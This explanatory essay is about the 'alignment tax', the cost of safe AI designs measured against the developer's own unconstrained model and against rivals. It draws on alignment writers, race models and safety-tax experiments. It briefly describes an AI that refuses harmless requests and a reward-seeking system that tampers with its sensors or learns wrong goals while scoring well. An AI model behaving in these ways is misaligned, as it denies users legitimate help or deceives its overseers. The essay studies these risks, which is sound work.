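# Judging a safe AI design against what its own developer would otherwise ship

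## What does it mean to compare a safe design with its developer's own alternative?

An alignment technique is a method of training or running an AI system so that it acts as its developers and users intend. It is meant to prevent misalignment, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Developers apply many of these techniques after pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a model, in which the model learns patterns from very large amounts of data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model further towards the answers they prefer. In safety fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on extra data meant to make it safer. Some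 techniques are used during pre-training itself, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes one that adds synthetic data to the pre-training data. Others leave the model unchanged and add software around it, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests.

A safe design is a system that a developer builds or runs with a safety technique. The unconstrained alternative is what the same developer would have shipped without that technique. The difference between the two is what the developer gives up by using the technique, which can be performance, money or time.

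Safety training can hurt performance because it adjusts the same network that holds the model's other skills. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering.

Safety work also takes computing power, which the lab then cannot use for anything else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, taking compute from customers gives them worse service but does not delay new capabilities, while taking it from capability research does delay them.

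The same applies to staff and calendar time. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to projects that include alignment.

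### The alignment tax

Researchers call these costs the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI safety, defines it as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with an unaligned alternative. Despite the name, much of the tax is not money. The wiki entry counts developer time, extra compute and lost performance, and the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* sorts the costs into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes.

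The LessWrong entry describes two extremes. With No Tax, a developer loses no performance by aligning its system, so it has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With Max Tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so alignment is impossible in practice and the developer either deploys an unaligned system or gets no benefit from AI. According to the entry, real cases probably fall between these extremes. It credits the researcher Paul Christiano with two responses, which are to find the will to pay the tax and to reduce it. A smaller tax should help adoption considerably. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that developers are more likely to use a technique that is simple to implement and does little damage to general capabilities.

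No Tax may not be the best case, however. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment could make a system more capable than its unaligned counterpart. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* offers some precedent, noting that alignment training has sometimes raised models' scores on several benchmarks.

The performance part of the tax is easy to write down. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a subtraction:

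$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after it, and $\Phi$ is the score on a broad set of tests. A positive result means the score fell after safety training, and a negative result means it rose. The first term is the score of a paired baseline, which is the same model without the technique and serves as the experimental control. A developer might never have shipped that model, in which case the subtraction still measures the technique's effect on the model but not what the developer gave up.

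Authors disagree about whether the result has to be positive. The survey on trustworthiness includes the loss in its definition, which states that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, points out that the studies behind such claims measure several different things, and it recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall. That position seems sounder, if only because a definition that assumes a loss excludes the cases where scores went up.

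### Internal and external comparisons

That formula compares the safe design with the developer's own alternative and doesn't include any rival. The same comparison works for speed. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from a group that studies how to use potentially misaligned AI safely, offers several definitions of a system's usefulness. One is the developer's rate of progress towards its goals, relative to its rate if it completely ignored the risk of its own AI acting badly. The effect of a safety measure might then be equivalent to a 20% slowdown.

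An external comparison judges the safe design against other developers' systems. Kokotajlo (2020) does this in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asking how a system's performance, cost and date of arrival compare with those of competing systems.

Suppose a developer's unconstrained model scores 100 on a test that customers care about, and the safe version scores 95. The safe version loses 5 points relative to the developer's own alternative. It would be 5 points ahead of the nearest rival's product if that product scored 90, and 4 points behind if it scored 99. The safety technique is the same in both cases, and so is the 5-point loss.

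The relation between these numbers is general. Write $U$ for the score of the unconstrained alternative, $S$ for the safe design and $R$ for the nearest rival's product. Then

$$S - R = (U - R) - (U - S)$$

The left side is the safe design's margin over the rival. The first bracket is the developer's lead, or how far its best unconstrained system is ahead of the rival's. The second bracket is the tax. So:

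**margin = lead − tax**

This is arithmetic that holds for any three numbers on a common scale, and it is not a prediction about AI. The safe design stays ahead exactly when the tax is smaller than the lead, so a person needs to know both. The table gives the two cases above and adds a third.

| Case | Unconstrained | Safe | Nearest rival | Lead | Tax | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant rival | 100 | 95 | 90 | 10 | 5 | +5 |
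| Close rival | 100 | 95 | 99 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Distant rival, costly technique | 120 | 95 | 90 | 30 | 25 | +5 |

An engineer who makes only the internal comparison finds a tax of 5 in both of the first two cases, and cannot tell that the technique moves the developer out of first place in one of them. Something similar happened when Anthropic held back the first version of Claude. Amodei told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that the company waited roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. This was just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences". Anthropic chose the length of the delay, but the commercial effect depended heavily on what another company released in the meantime.

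The external comparison, by contrast, doesn't show how much a developer would gain by dropping its technique. A customer looking at published scores sees a safe design 5 points ahead of its rival in both the first case and the third. But the developer in the first case would gain 5 points by dropping its technique, while the developer in the third would gain 25, so a manager at the latter has much more reason to ask whether the technique is worth keeping.

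The effect of that gain on the developer's competitive position also depends on how close the rival is. In the first two cases, the developer gains the same 5 points by dropping the technique. Those points widen an already comfortable lead over a distant rival, but with a close rival they move the developer from 4 points behind to 1 point ahead.

### Lead and tax in units of time

Subtracting the tax from the lead only works if both are in the same units. A five-point loss on a benchmark can't be subtracted from a three-month lead. When the tax is a delay, both can be measured in time, and Anthropic's postponement is close to a real example. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months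 ahead of Chinese models. If its nearest rival doesn't wait too, a developer that waits six weeks keeps about half of a three-month lead, but one with a one-month lead ends up about two weeks behind.

Those sums assume that the delay set Anthropic back by the full six weeks. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pre-training one set of models and planned to spend that time on their later training anyway. If so, the delay set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. We can't tell from the announcement alone, because only Anthropic knows its schedule. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes more generally that the company has at many points given up "revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. These are different kinds of loss, because a company with no competitors could give up revenue but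 would have no lead to give up.

When a safety tax takes the form of a slower pace, the delay grows with the length of the project. An essay from Redwood Research gives separate examples of a 20% slowdown and a competitor one year behind. Suppose a developer faces both, and the competitor keeps to its own pace. At 80% of full speed, a project that would have taken two years takes two and a half, so the developer finishes six months late and still beats the competitor by six months. A project that would have taken five years takes six and a quarter, which is fifteen months late, and the competitor finishes first. The break-even point is a project that would have taken four years. A technique that looks acceptable over one generation of models can therefore use up the whole lead over several, even though the slowdown relative to the developer's own alternative stays at 20%.

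### When the rival pays a tax too

So far the rival's score has been a fixed number. A rival may also be holding back for the sake of safety, and a well-known model of AI races takes this into account. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published it in 2016, and Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate and extend it. Each firm has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The number $s$ is the chance that the firm avoids disaster if it wins, and it is also the amount of speed the firm gives up, so that a firm's score in the race is $c - s$. The highest score wins. For two firms the margin is

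$$(c_1 - c_2) - (s_1 - s_2)$$

which is the lead, now measured between the two firms' unconstrained capabilities, minus the difference between their taxes. If both firms pay the same tax, it cancels out.

The model also predicts how much safety the leading firm will choose when every firm knows the others' capabilities. This depends on the firm's lead, $\Delta$, and on enmity, $e$, which is how bad a firm considers a rival's victory as a fraction of how bad it considers a disaster. The leader chooses full safety if its lead is at least $e$, and $s = \Delta / e$ otherwise.

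With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.25. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.15, so winning would be worth less than 0.15 to it. Losing to the leader is worth 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, so the runner-up has no reason to cut. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up would gain by undercutting it.

The leader in this example accepts a tax of 0.25 with a lead of only 0.1, and it can do so only because the runner-up accepts a tax too. The model is crude, since each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit and a disaster wipes out every firm's payoff equally. Even so, the tax a firm can accept in the model depends on the size of its lead and how its rival behaves, both of which the firm's internal comparison leaves out.

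### Two kinds of competitiveness

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) introduced the distinction between two further terms that describe whether a safe design is good enough to be worth building. Training competitiveness is whether a developer with a reasonable lead could build the safe design without losing all of that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system is good enough for what people want advanced AI to do.

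Training competitiveness is close to asking whether the lead exceeds the tax, where the tax is the cost of building the system. Performance competitiveness depends on what the job requires. A safe design that scores 95 passes if the work needs 90 and fails if it needs 98, whatever the unconstrained model would have scored. Hubinger wants proposals to be competitive as well as aligned, so he rejects doing nothing. A developer that builds nothing can't directly cause a catastrophe, but it also doesn't improve on what would have happened by default.

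## Which rival did the people who framed the question have in mind?

Training competitiveness depends on the developer's lead over at least one other team. Two influential texts from before Hubinger's paper use more abstract comparisons. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a second project with the same resources and no scruples, and Paul Christiano chose an unsafe algorithm and asked how close a safe version could come to it.

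### Two projects with the same resources

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The alignment tax entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists his February 2017 essay on development time as further reading. He wrote it for readers who accepted that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal but doubted that an aligned one would take much longer to build.

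He compares two projects. One hurries where it can, stays careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success, and produces an aligned advanced AI. The other cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. Both have the same ideas about AI capabilities and similar computing power. Yudkowsky proposes that the careful project will ordinarily take at least 50% longer, or two years longer, whichever is less. If the corner-cutting project takes $T$ years, the minimum delay in years is

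$$\min(0.5\,T,\; 2)$$

A two-year project would take at least one more year if done carefully. The two limits, 50% and two years, are equal for a four-year project. For longer projects the minimum delay stays at two years, so it is a smaller percentage of the original length, such as 20% for a ten-year project.

Yudkowsky's corner-cutting project is a separate organisation, but he assumes it has the same quality of ideas and the same computing power as the careful one. Organisations get ahead of each other largely through those two advantages, so the main difference left is care. In effect he makes an internal comparison, because the second project is close to what the first would have been if it had stopped being careful. However, the two times he compares may be for different products, since the careful project may build something more limited, such as an AI that only carries out bounded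 tasks, while the other builds a superintelligence without limits.

The 50% figure isn't enough to predict who would win a race, because it leaves out any head start. Suppose the careful project starts three months early, about the gap Amodei described between leading US companies. If it takes 50% longer than the corner-cutting project, it finishes first only when the corner-cutting project needs less than six months.

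### Do the engineering analogies support the figure?

Yudkowsky draws most of his outside evidence from fields where failure has serious consequences. Engineers check a space probe with unusual care because nobody can repair it after launch. He puts the cost per line of NASA's nearly bug-free code at 100 times the usual. He thinks the developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, probably spent far more than 50% extra time on each function, and that genuine safety needs probably add over 50% for hospital equipment. He also compares rockets with aeroplanes, nuclear power stations with coal-fired ones, and surgery on people with surgery on large plants where a 10% death rate is acceptable.

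These examples make a long delay believable, but they are weak evidence for a particular number. Several of the percentages are his own guesses. The NASA figure is a cost, while his claim is about time, and a hundredfold cost need not mean a hundredfold delay if many reviewers work at once. A nuclear plant differs from a coal plant in much more than its safety work. OpenBSD is a closer match because he compares it with other operating systems, but its developers also gave up some features to keep the code smaller.

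He also chose cases where safety is known to be expensive. His list has no example like the fuse, which protects an electrical circuit at almost no cost. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that a fuse does a simple job that engineers can test in advance, whereas an aligned AI has to work the first time in conditions that nobody can fully test.

He also argues that people underestimate how long software takes. He recalls an experiment in which students gave nearly identical estimates for the best case and the average case, then usually did slightly worse than their own worst-case estimate. That is a good reason to expect a late finish, but the corner-cutting project is software too. If both projects take twice as long as planned, the ratio of their durations stays the same. It grows only if safety work overruns by a larger proportion than the rest of the work.

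Yudkowsky has a reason to expect a gap, since a team doesn't know in advance which part of its system will fail. The Space Shuttle's engineers, for example, could not have reinforced only the O-rings, the rubber seals that failed, without knowing that they were the weak point. A careful AI team would therefore have to over-engineer everything. It would also do by hand some of the work that a reckless team could leave to the AI's own self-improvement. It would build a separate AI to inspect the main one, wait for people to approve major actions, and stop to investigate strange behaviour that a reckless team would just patch until the system ran.

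This list is better evidence than the rockets because each item compares two ways of running the same AI project. "At least 50%" seems a reasonable guess for a project that takes all these precautions, but the analogies could still support 30% or 300% about equally well.

### An unaligned algorithm as the benchmark

In March 2018 Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described his goal as AI that is both aligned with human interests and competitive with unaligned AI. To make competitiveness concrete, he kept particular unaligned algorithms in mind and tried to design a safe variant of each.

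One of his benchmarks trains three components in parallel. The first learns to predict what the system will observe after a sequence of actions. The second learns from human-scored examples to predict how highly people would rate such a sequence. The third learns to choose actions roughly as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, learns to choose moves. This component searches ahead through many possible sequences, finds the most promising action and trains itself to pick that action sooner. Christiano thinks it plausible that a very powerful version could decisively outcompete humans.

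Christiano also thinks the benchmark would be dangerous, because it searches for outcomes that look good to the people scoring them. Tampering with the cameras is often easier than improving the world, so a powerful search would tend to find ways to tamper. Training might also produce a network that has the wrong goals but still scores well. Christiano hopes his research can lead to a variant that is nearly as good as the benchmark and does nothing terrible.

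The comparison is between an algorithm and a safer version of itself, and no company appears in it. But his reason for making it is external. He argues that the further the safe version falls short, the stronger the pressure on everyone to give up on aligned AI and "take their chances".

He put the point more strongly in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, where he called competitive pressure, in some sense, "the only reason there's a problem". If people could hold on to what they own without keeping up, a cautious person could develop AI slowly. As things are, faster technological progress brings a larger share of the world's resources, so anyone who waits while others hurry ends up with a smaller share.

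He qualified this in the same answer, saying that most people want to be richer next year and that many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical, even if nobody forced them to hurry. He guessed that without competition the problem might be "a third as large". This is a rough number from a conversation, but if it is about right, a sizeable part of the problem comes from developers' own impatience. A developer with no rivals would still be tempted by what it could gain from shipping its unconstrained alternative instead of its safe design.

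### A recipe for aligning any AI

Christiano's approach has a more ambitious version, which he debated online with Wei Dai, a frequent critic of alignment proposals. In the post that started the debate, an AI system counts as competitive if it is nearly as efficient as any other system, aligned or unaligned, that people could build. That includes even systems that no developer has thought of yet.

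A general method for aligning AI systems would meet the standard. Dai asked Christiano whether he was looking for a transformation $T$ that turns any AI system $A$ into an aligned system $T(A)$ that is just as efficient. Applying $T$ would take a fixed amount of work, however large $A$ is. Dai thought it obvious that no such transformation exists. Dai argued more broadly that an AI that follows complex human values has to be more complicated than one that doesn't, and that complexity makes a system harder to design, maintain and secure.

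Christiano replied that he wanted something weaker. For a given research programme, he hoped for a recipe for using its hardware, models and training methods to build a harmless AI competitive with whatever the programme would otherwise produce. He expected such recipes to exist for some programmes and not others. Ideally, the extra work would be sublinear, growing more slowly than the effort put into the programme itself.

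Suppose a programme grows from 100 units of effort to 10,000. If alignment always adds 10%, the extra work grows from 10 units to 1,000. If the extra work instead grows with the square root of the effort, it grows from 10 units to only 100, which is 1% of the larger programme. In this sublinear case, the alignment tax shrinks towards zero as a share of total effort as AI projects get bigger.

Christiano had seen no strong argument that the extra work must grow in proportion. He asked whether aligned systems would need 1,000% more work, 10% or 0.1%, and didn't find it obvious that the answer was closer to 100% than to 1%. Yudkowsky found it hard to imagine how anyone could object to 50%. Their views are closer on very long projects, because Yudkowsky's two-year limit is fixed and so becomes a smaller percentage as projects get longer.

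Dai also objected that researchers might find a recipe for one programme and a recipe for another, and then discover that neither works on a system that combines the two. A developer could build that combined system unaligned and outcompete everyone who waited for a safe version. Dai concluded that the whole world's research has to count as one programme. Christiano's plan was to handle each technique separately and then the combinations, starting with those that people seemed likely to deploy. I think this concedes something to Dai, since a researcher following the plan has to forecast what other developers will build before choosing what to align.

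Christiano hoped that even a proof that some programme has no safe counterpart might be useful, because it could persuade people to treat that programme with care. Dai doubted that it would persuade them, because they could always suppose that some quite different aligned design would be able to compete.

*What is it to solve the alignment problem* sets a lower standard. One of its conditions is that people become able to get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligence from some superintelligent agents. An aligned system could meet this condition and still be much less efficient than the best unaligned one.

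### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano's two responses to the alignment tax are to pay it and to reduce it. The EA Forum entry explains that people can get the tax paid by persuading individual developers or by helping groups of them coordinate. To reduce it, researchers can speed up work on kinds of AI that are easier to align, such as systems whose beliefs people can read, or make existing kinds easier to align.

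The two responses need different information. A researcher can find out whether a new method has reduced the tax by training a model with and without the method, and no other company has to be involved. It is harder to find out whether a developer would accept the tax, because a developer that would accept a 10% loss if its rivals did the same might refuse to accept it alone.

The responses also depend on each other. According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, reducing the tax means making it low enough that developers would be willing to pay it. To know when the tax is low enough, a researcher therefore has to know something about how much the developer would be willing to pay, and so about the developer's rivals.

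### A lead over other teams

Hubinger's test of training competitiveness is lenient, since a developer only has to keep some of its lead. A team that starts twelve months ahead and finishes one week ahead passes. The test is also hard to apply, because Hubinger assumes a "reasonable lead" without saying how large that is.

Hubinger's definition refers to a lead over other teams, but when he applies the test, he mostly compares training methods that the same team could have used. One of the 11 proposals trains an AI by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) in a complex simulated environment that rewards cooperation and honesty. Hubinger worries that this would be much less training competitive than simple language modelling, because collecting the data is harder and the system learns less from each example. He adds that the comparison is irrelevant if language modelling can't produce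 a powerful enough system.

Hubinger's test of performance competitiveness is whether the finished system is good enough for its uses, which can be judged without comparing it to another team's system. One proposal trains a model to imitate a person who can consult copies of the model. Hubinger expects such a system to be good at general decision-making but bad at fine motor control. It could still pass the test if most of the valuable work is mental.

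Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for the *Alignment Newsletter*, described performance competitiveness differently, as whether the trained model performs well "relative to other models that could be trained". This is nearer to the internal comparison, since a developer's unconstrained alternative is one of the models it could have trained. A safe model that does every job people want, but at half the speed of an unsafe one, passes Hubinger's test but might fail Shah's.

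One commenter on the paper doubted that training and performance need separate names. If more training always produces a better model, a weak model is just one that needs more training, and the only question is how much each unit of training improves performance. Another replied that most training methods level off. AlphaZero's playing strength, for instance, eventually almost stopped rising. If a safe method levels off below what users need, more training won't help, so the distinction seems worth keeping.

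Hubinger gives three ways in which a safe and competitive system could reduce the risk of catastrophe, and each implies a different comparison. The system could show other developers how to build safe AI, and they will compare it with what they would otherwise build. It could help with alignment research, which only requires it to be good at research. Or it could give its developer a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to settle the outcome for everyone, but it would have to beat its actual rivals to do so.

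### Performance, cost and date

Of these writers, Kokotajlo most consistently defines competitiveness against outside rivals. His three kinds of competitiveness (performance, cost and date) resemble the taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, but he always measures them against a competing system.

He illustrates them with three imagined futures. In the first, which he calls FOOM, one AI system reaches a threshold and then improves so quickly that whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage. In the second, a gradual economic takeover, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, and no single group has most of the power. In the third, a final conflict, a few powerful factions scheme against each other for almost a decade, and the quality of their AI advisers matters more than the price.

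| Imagined future | What mainly decides the outcome | A cost of safety that matters much less |
|---|---|---|
| FOOM | Date | Higher expense |
| Gradual economic takeover | Cost and performance | Late arrival |
| Final conflict | Performance | Higher expense |

Kokotajlo writes that a project loses in the FOOM scenario if its system takes 100 days longer to build than its competitor's, even if the system is twice as capable and half the price. In a gradual takeover, the 100 days would hardly matter and the system should do very well. The developer's comparison with what it would otherwise ship could be identical in both scenarios, with the same technique adding the same 100 days.

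The type of contest also changes which safety technique looks best. Kokotajlo expects value learning, which trains advanced AI systems to have human values, to be slow to get right but cheap and effective once it works. That suits a gradual takeover. He also considers impact regularisation, which makes an AI avoid large effects on the world. Such an AI might do well in an ordinary economy, but it would be a poor adviser to a world leader who wants a large effect. He offers these as quick illustrations, not forecasts.

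Even here, he makes an internal comparison. He calls value learning competitive because developers could add it to the best existing systems without much extra cost or loss of performance. This compares a system that uses the technique with the same system without it.

### From cost to competitive pressure

Most of these authors measure what a developer gives up for safety against what that same developer would otherwise ship, but they care about the loss because other developers are competing. Yudkowsky's essay is the least explicit about its reasons, though the second project it describes, which takes every shortcut, is almost certainly meant as a competitor.

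Going from the internal cost to the external worry is legitimate in one special case. If the rival can build the same unconstrained system as the developer, and does, then the rival's score $R$ equals the developer's unconstrained score $U$. The lead is zero, and the safe design's margin over the rival is

$$S - R = S - U = -\text{tax}$$

The developer then falls behind its rivals by exactly the amount of the tax, so comparing the safe design with what the developer would otherwise ship also shows how it compares with what rivals ship. Yudkowsky's two projects come close to this case because he gives them the same ideas and similar computing power. Christiano's benchmark fits it if the unsafe algorithm is public and rivals can afford to run it.

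Outside this case, the tax can be a poor guide to competitive pressure. If the tax is 2 points, a developer that is 11 points behind would still be 9 points behind if it abandoned safety.

Christiano gives a reason to expect small leads. He told 80,000 Hours that the first developers of very advanced AI will probably be working in a world that already has a lot of AI almost as good as theirs, so they won't have much time to spare. But a rival with similar abilities might still choose to use the safety technique, and in models of races, that choice is something to be explained. Kokotajlo expects that at least one unaligned AI will cut ethical corners that aligned ones won't. He adds that the gains could plausibly be small, in which case they would matter only if competition were extremely intense.

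Christiano also doesn't say how large a shortfall would lead developers to abandon aligned AI. He argues only that a larger shortfall creates more pressure to do so. A safe model that is 1% worse might lose no customers, or it might lose nearly all of them if switching is free and buyers always choose the highest-scoring model.

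## How large is the cost against the same developer's unconstrained model?

Experiments can show whether a safe model is 1% worse or 50% worse than the same model without the safety technique, at least for one technique and one model at a time. Results published since 2025 range from a slight gain to a loss of about half the model's score on reasoning tests. Some of that variation comes from differences between techniques, and some from what the experimenters counted as worse.

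### Performance, development and time

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, defines the performance tax as the drop from the unaligned model's score $Z$ on some capability to the aligned model's lower score $Z'$. The development tax is the effort and money spent aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate its answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pre-trained model into one aligned well enough to release.

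Leike's main example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that the company trained with human feedback to follow instructions. He guesses that developing InstructGPT cost roughly 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost doesn't depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger would take a similar amount of effort but a smaller share of the budget. In practice, he thinks developers spend more on aligning their larger models because a more expensive model justifies more effort.

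The time tax comes from steps that have to happen in order. OpenAI collected prompts and example answers, fine-tuned the model on them, had people compare its answers, trained a second model to predict those comparisons, and used the predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning. People then evaluated the result. This took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce a pretty good model in three months, since it could reuse much of the data and code. He warned against extrapolating from this, because at some point people will struggle to judge the work of more capable models, and developers will need different methods.

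### Lost performance as extra computing

It isn't obvious how much a five-point loss on a benchmark matters. Leike suggests measuring how much extra computing the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to raise its score from $Z'$ to the unconstrained model's $Z$. If it needs $T$% more, the alignment tax is $T$%.

One way to spend extra computing is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the best. If the aligned model always needs best-of-2 to match the unaligned model's single answer, it uses twice the computing, which is a 100% tax. If it needs $n$ answers on a fraction $f$ of tasks and one answer on the rest, the tax is

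$$T = f \times (n - 1)$$

Leike also gives the example of a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, and he multiplies 4 by 10% to get a tax of 40%. But the unaligned model would also write one answer to each of those tasks, so only three of the four are extra and the formula gives 30%. Over 100 tasks, the aligned model writes 90 + 40 = 130 answers instead of 100. The 40% figure would be right if the model first made one failed attempt at each hard task and then wrote four new answers.

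The tax can grow faster than the drop in success rate. Suppose an unaligned model solves 64% of tasks at the first attempt and the aligned version solves 40%. Suppose also that every attempt has the same independent chance of success and that a reliable checker can pick out a correct answer. Two attempts by the aligned model both fail 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so best-of-2 brings it back to 64%. This doubles the number of attempts, which is a tax of 100%. If the aligned model solved only 20% at the first attempt, it would need five attempts to reach at least 64%, a tax of 400%.

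Resampling works less well on real tasks, because a model may get some questions wrong every time and many kinds of work have no reliable checker. It also doesn't help when the safe model always refuses a harmless request. The conversion therefore works better for a model that has become less reliable than for one that has started refusing harmless requests.

A high percentage tax can still be small relative to the development budget. Leike imagines AI systems doing the alignment work for the next generation of AI. If that work would cost 1% of the new system's development budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%.

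### How a paired experiment works

To measure a performance tax, an experimenter makes two copies of a trained model, applies the safety technique to one, and leaves the other unchanged as the paired baseline. Both copies answer the same questions with the same instructions and the same limit on how long they can reason, and the same grader marks the answers. Because only the technique differs, it must have caused any gap between the scores, apart from chance. For a filter outside the model, the experimenter can run a single model with the filter on and off, then compare the computing bills and the number of refused requests.

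The comparison needs three kinds of test. Tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge show whether the model has lost ability. Harmful requests show whether the technique works, since a technique that changes nothing wouldn't reduce performance either. Harmless requests that look harmful, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process, show whether the model refuses tasks it can still do, which a mathematics test wouldn't reveal.

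The baseline can also be misleading if the copy with the safety technique gets extra mathematics practice that the baseline doesn't. The gap between the two copies then combines the effects of the practice and the technique. Separating the two effects requires giving the baseline the same practice.

### An early case with losses and gains

When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, the model's scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original pre-training data into the fine-tuning reversed most of the drop.

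Nevertheless, in tests on prompts from OpenAI's Playground, a website where customers try out models, people on average significantly preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred it even though GPT-3's prompts included worked examples to help it.

The two models differ in size as well as in training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training. The size difference favoured GPT-3, which makes InstructGPT's win more impressive. Leike adds that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, a comparison that comes closer to isolating training. He calls this a significantly negative tax on usability, one that standard benchmarks didn't capture well.

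InstructGPT was trained to do what users asked, so it is unsurprising that they liked it. A technique that only teaches a model to refuse has no such benefit to offset its drawbacks. Leike notes that the preference figures leave out content restrictions, which may add their own alignment tax when a model refuses legitimate requests.

### Safety training for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) ran paired tests on three such models with 32 billion parameters each. Other researchers had made the main one, s1.1-32B, by training an ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct, to reason.

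Huang and colleagues trained this model for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. Each SafeChain example has a harmful question, a long chain of thought and a refusal. Every DirectRefusal example has the same short chain of thought, followed immediately by a refusal.

They scored each version on AIME24 (problems from an American high-school mathematics competition), GPQA (PhD-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). They also asked 1,000 harmful questions and used another model to judge how many answers were harmful. All figures are percentages.

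| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B, no added safety training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |

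SafeChain lowered the model's average score by 7 points and roughly halved its harmful answers. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the average score by 31 points, which left the model worse at these tests than it had been before its reasoning training.

The averages are a little uncertain. AIME24 makes up a third of each average but has only 30 problems, so the 10-point drop on it with SafeChain is a difference of three problems. Chance is unlikely to explain the DirectRefusal result, since the score fell by more than 20 points on all three tests.

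Training on the same 1,000 SafeChain examples lowered GPQA scores by about 7 points for s1.1-32B, 8 for LIMO32B, and only 1 for DeepSeek32B. All three models are based on Qwen-32B-instruct but differ in their reasoning training. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek32B lost so little because the examples came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled its existing reasoning. However, its share of harmful answers also fell by only about 9 points. LIMO32B fared worst, losing performance with no gain in safety, as its share of harmful answers rose slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%.

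Training took very little compute. On eight high-end graphics processors, it took about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and about 15 with SafeChain. A developer who chose between the datasets only on training compute would have picked DirectRefusal, which reduced performance far more.

### Can the tax be zero?

These losses come from a crude recipe that trains the model only to refuse. Researchers have tried several remedies. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Lin and colleagues got the best results from merging the parameters of different versions of a model, though a slight loss remained. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which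 shorter chains of thought gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. In Huang's experiment, however, short chains did far more harm than long ones, so length can't be the whole explanation.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, came closest to removing the tax. Like OpenAI with InstructGPT, they mixed other material into the safety training, in this case mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems. They also changed how the model learns from the mixture. During training, a program repeatedly calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters. Sun and colleagues calculate one gradient from the safety examples, $g_s$, and another from the reasoning problems, $g_r$. When the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety gradient that works against reasoning:

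$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

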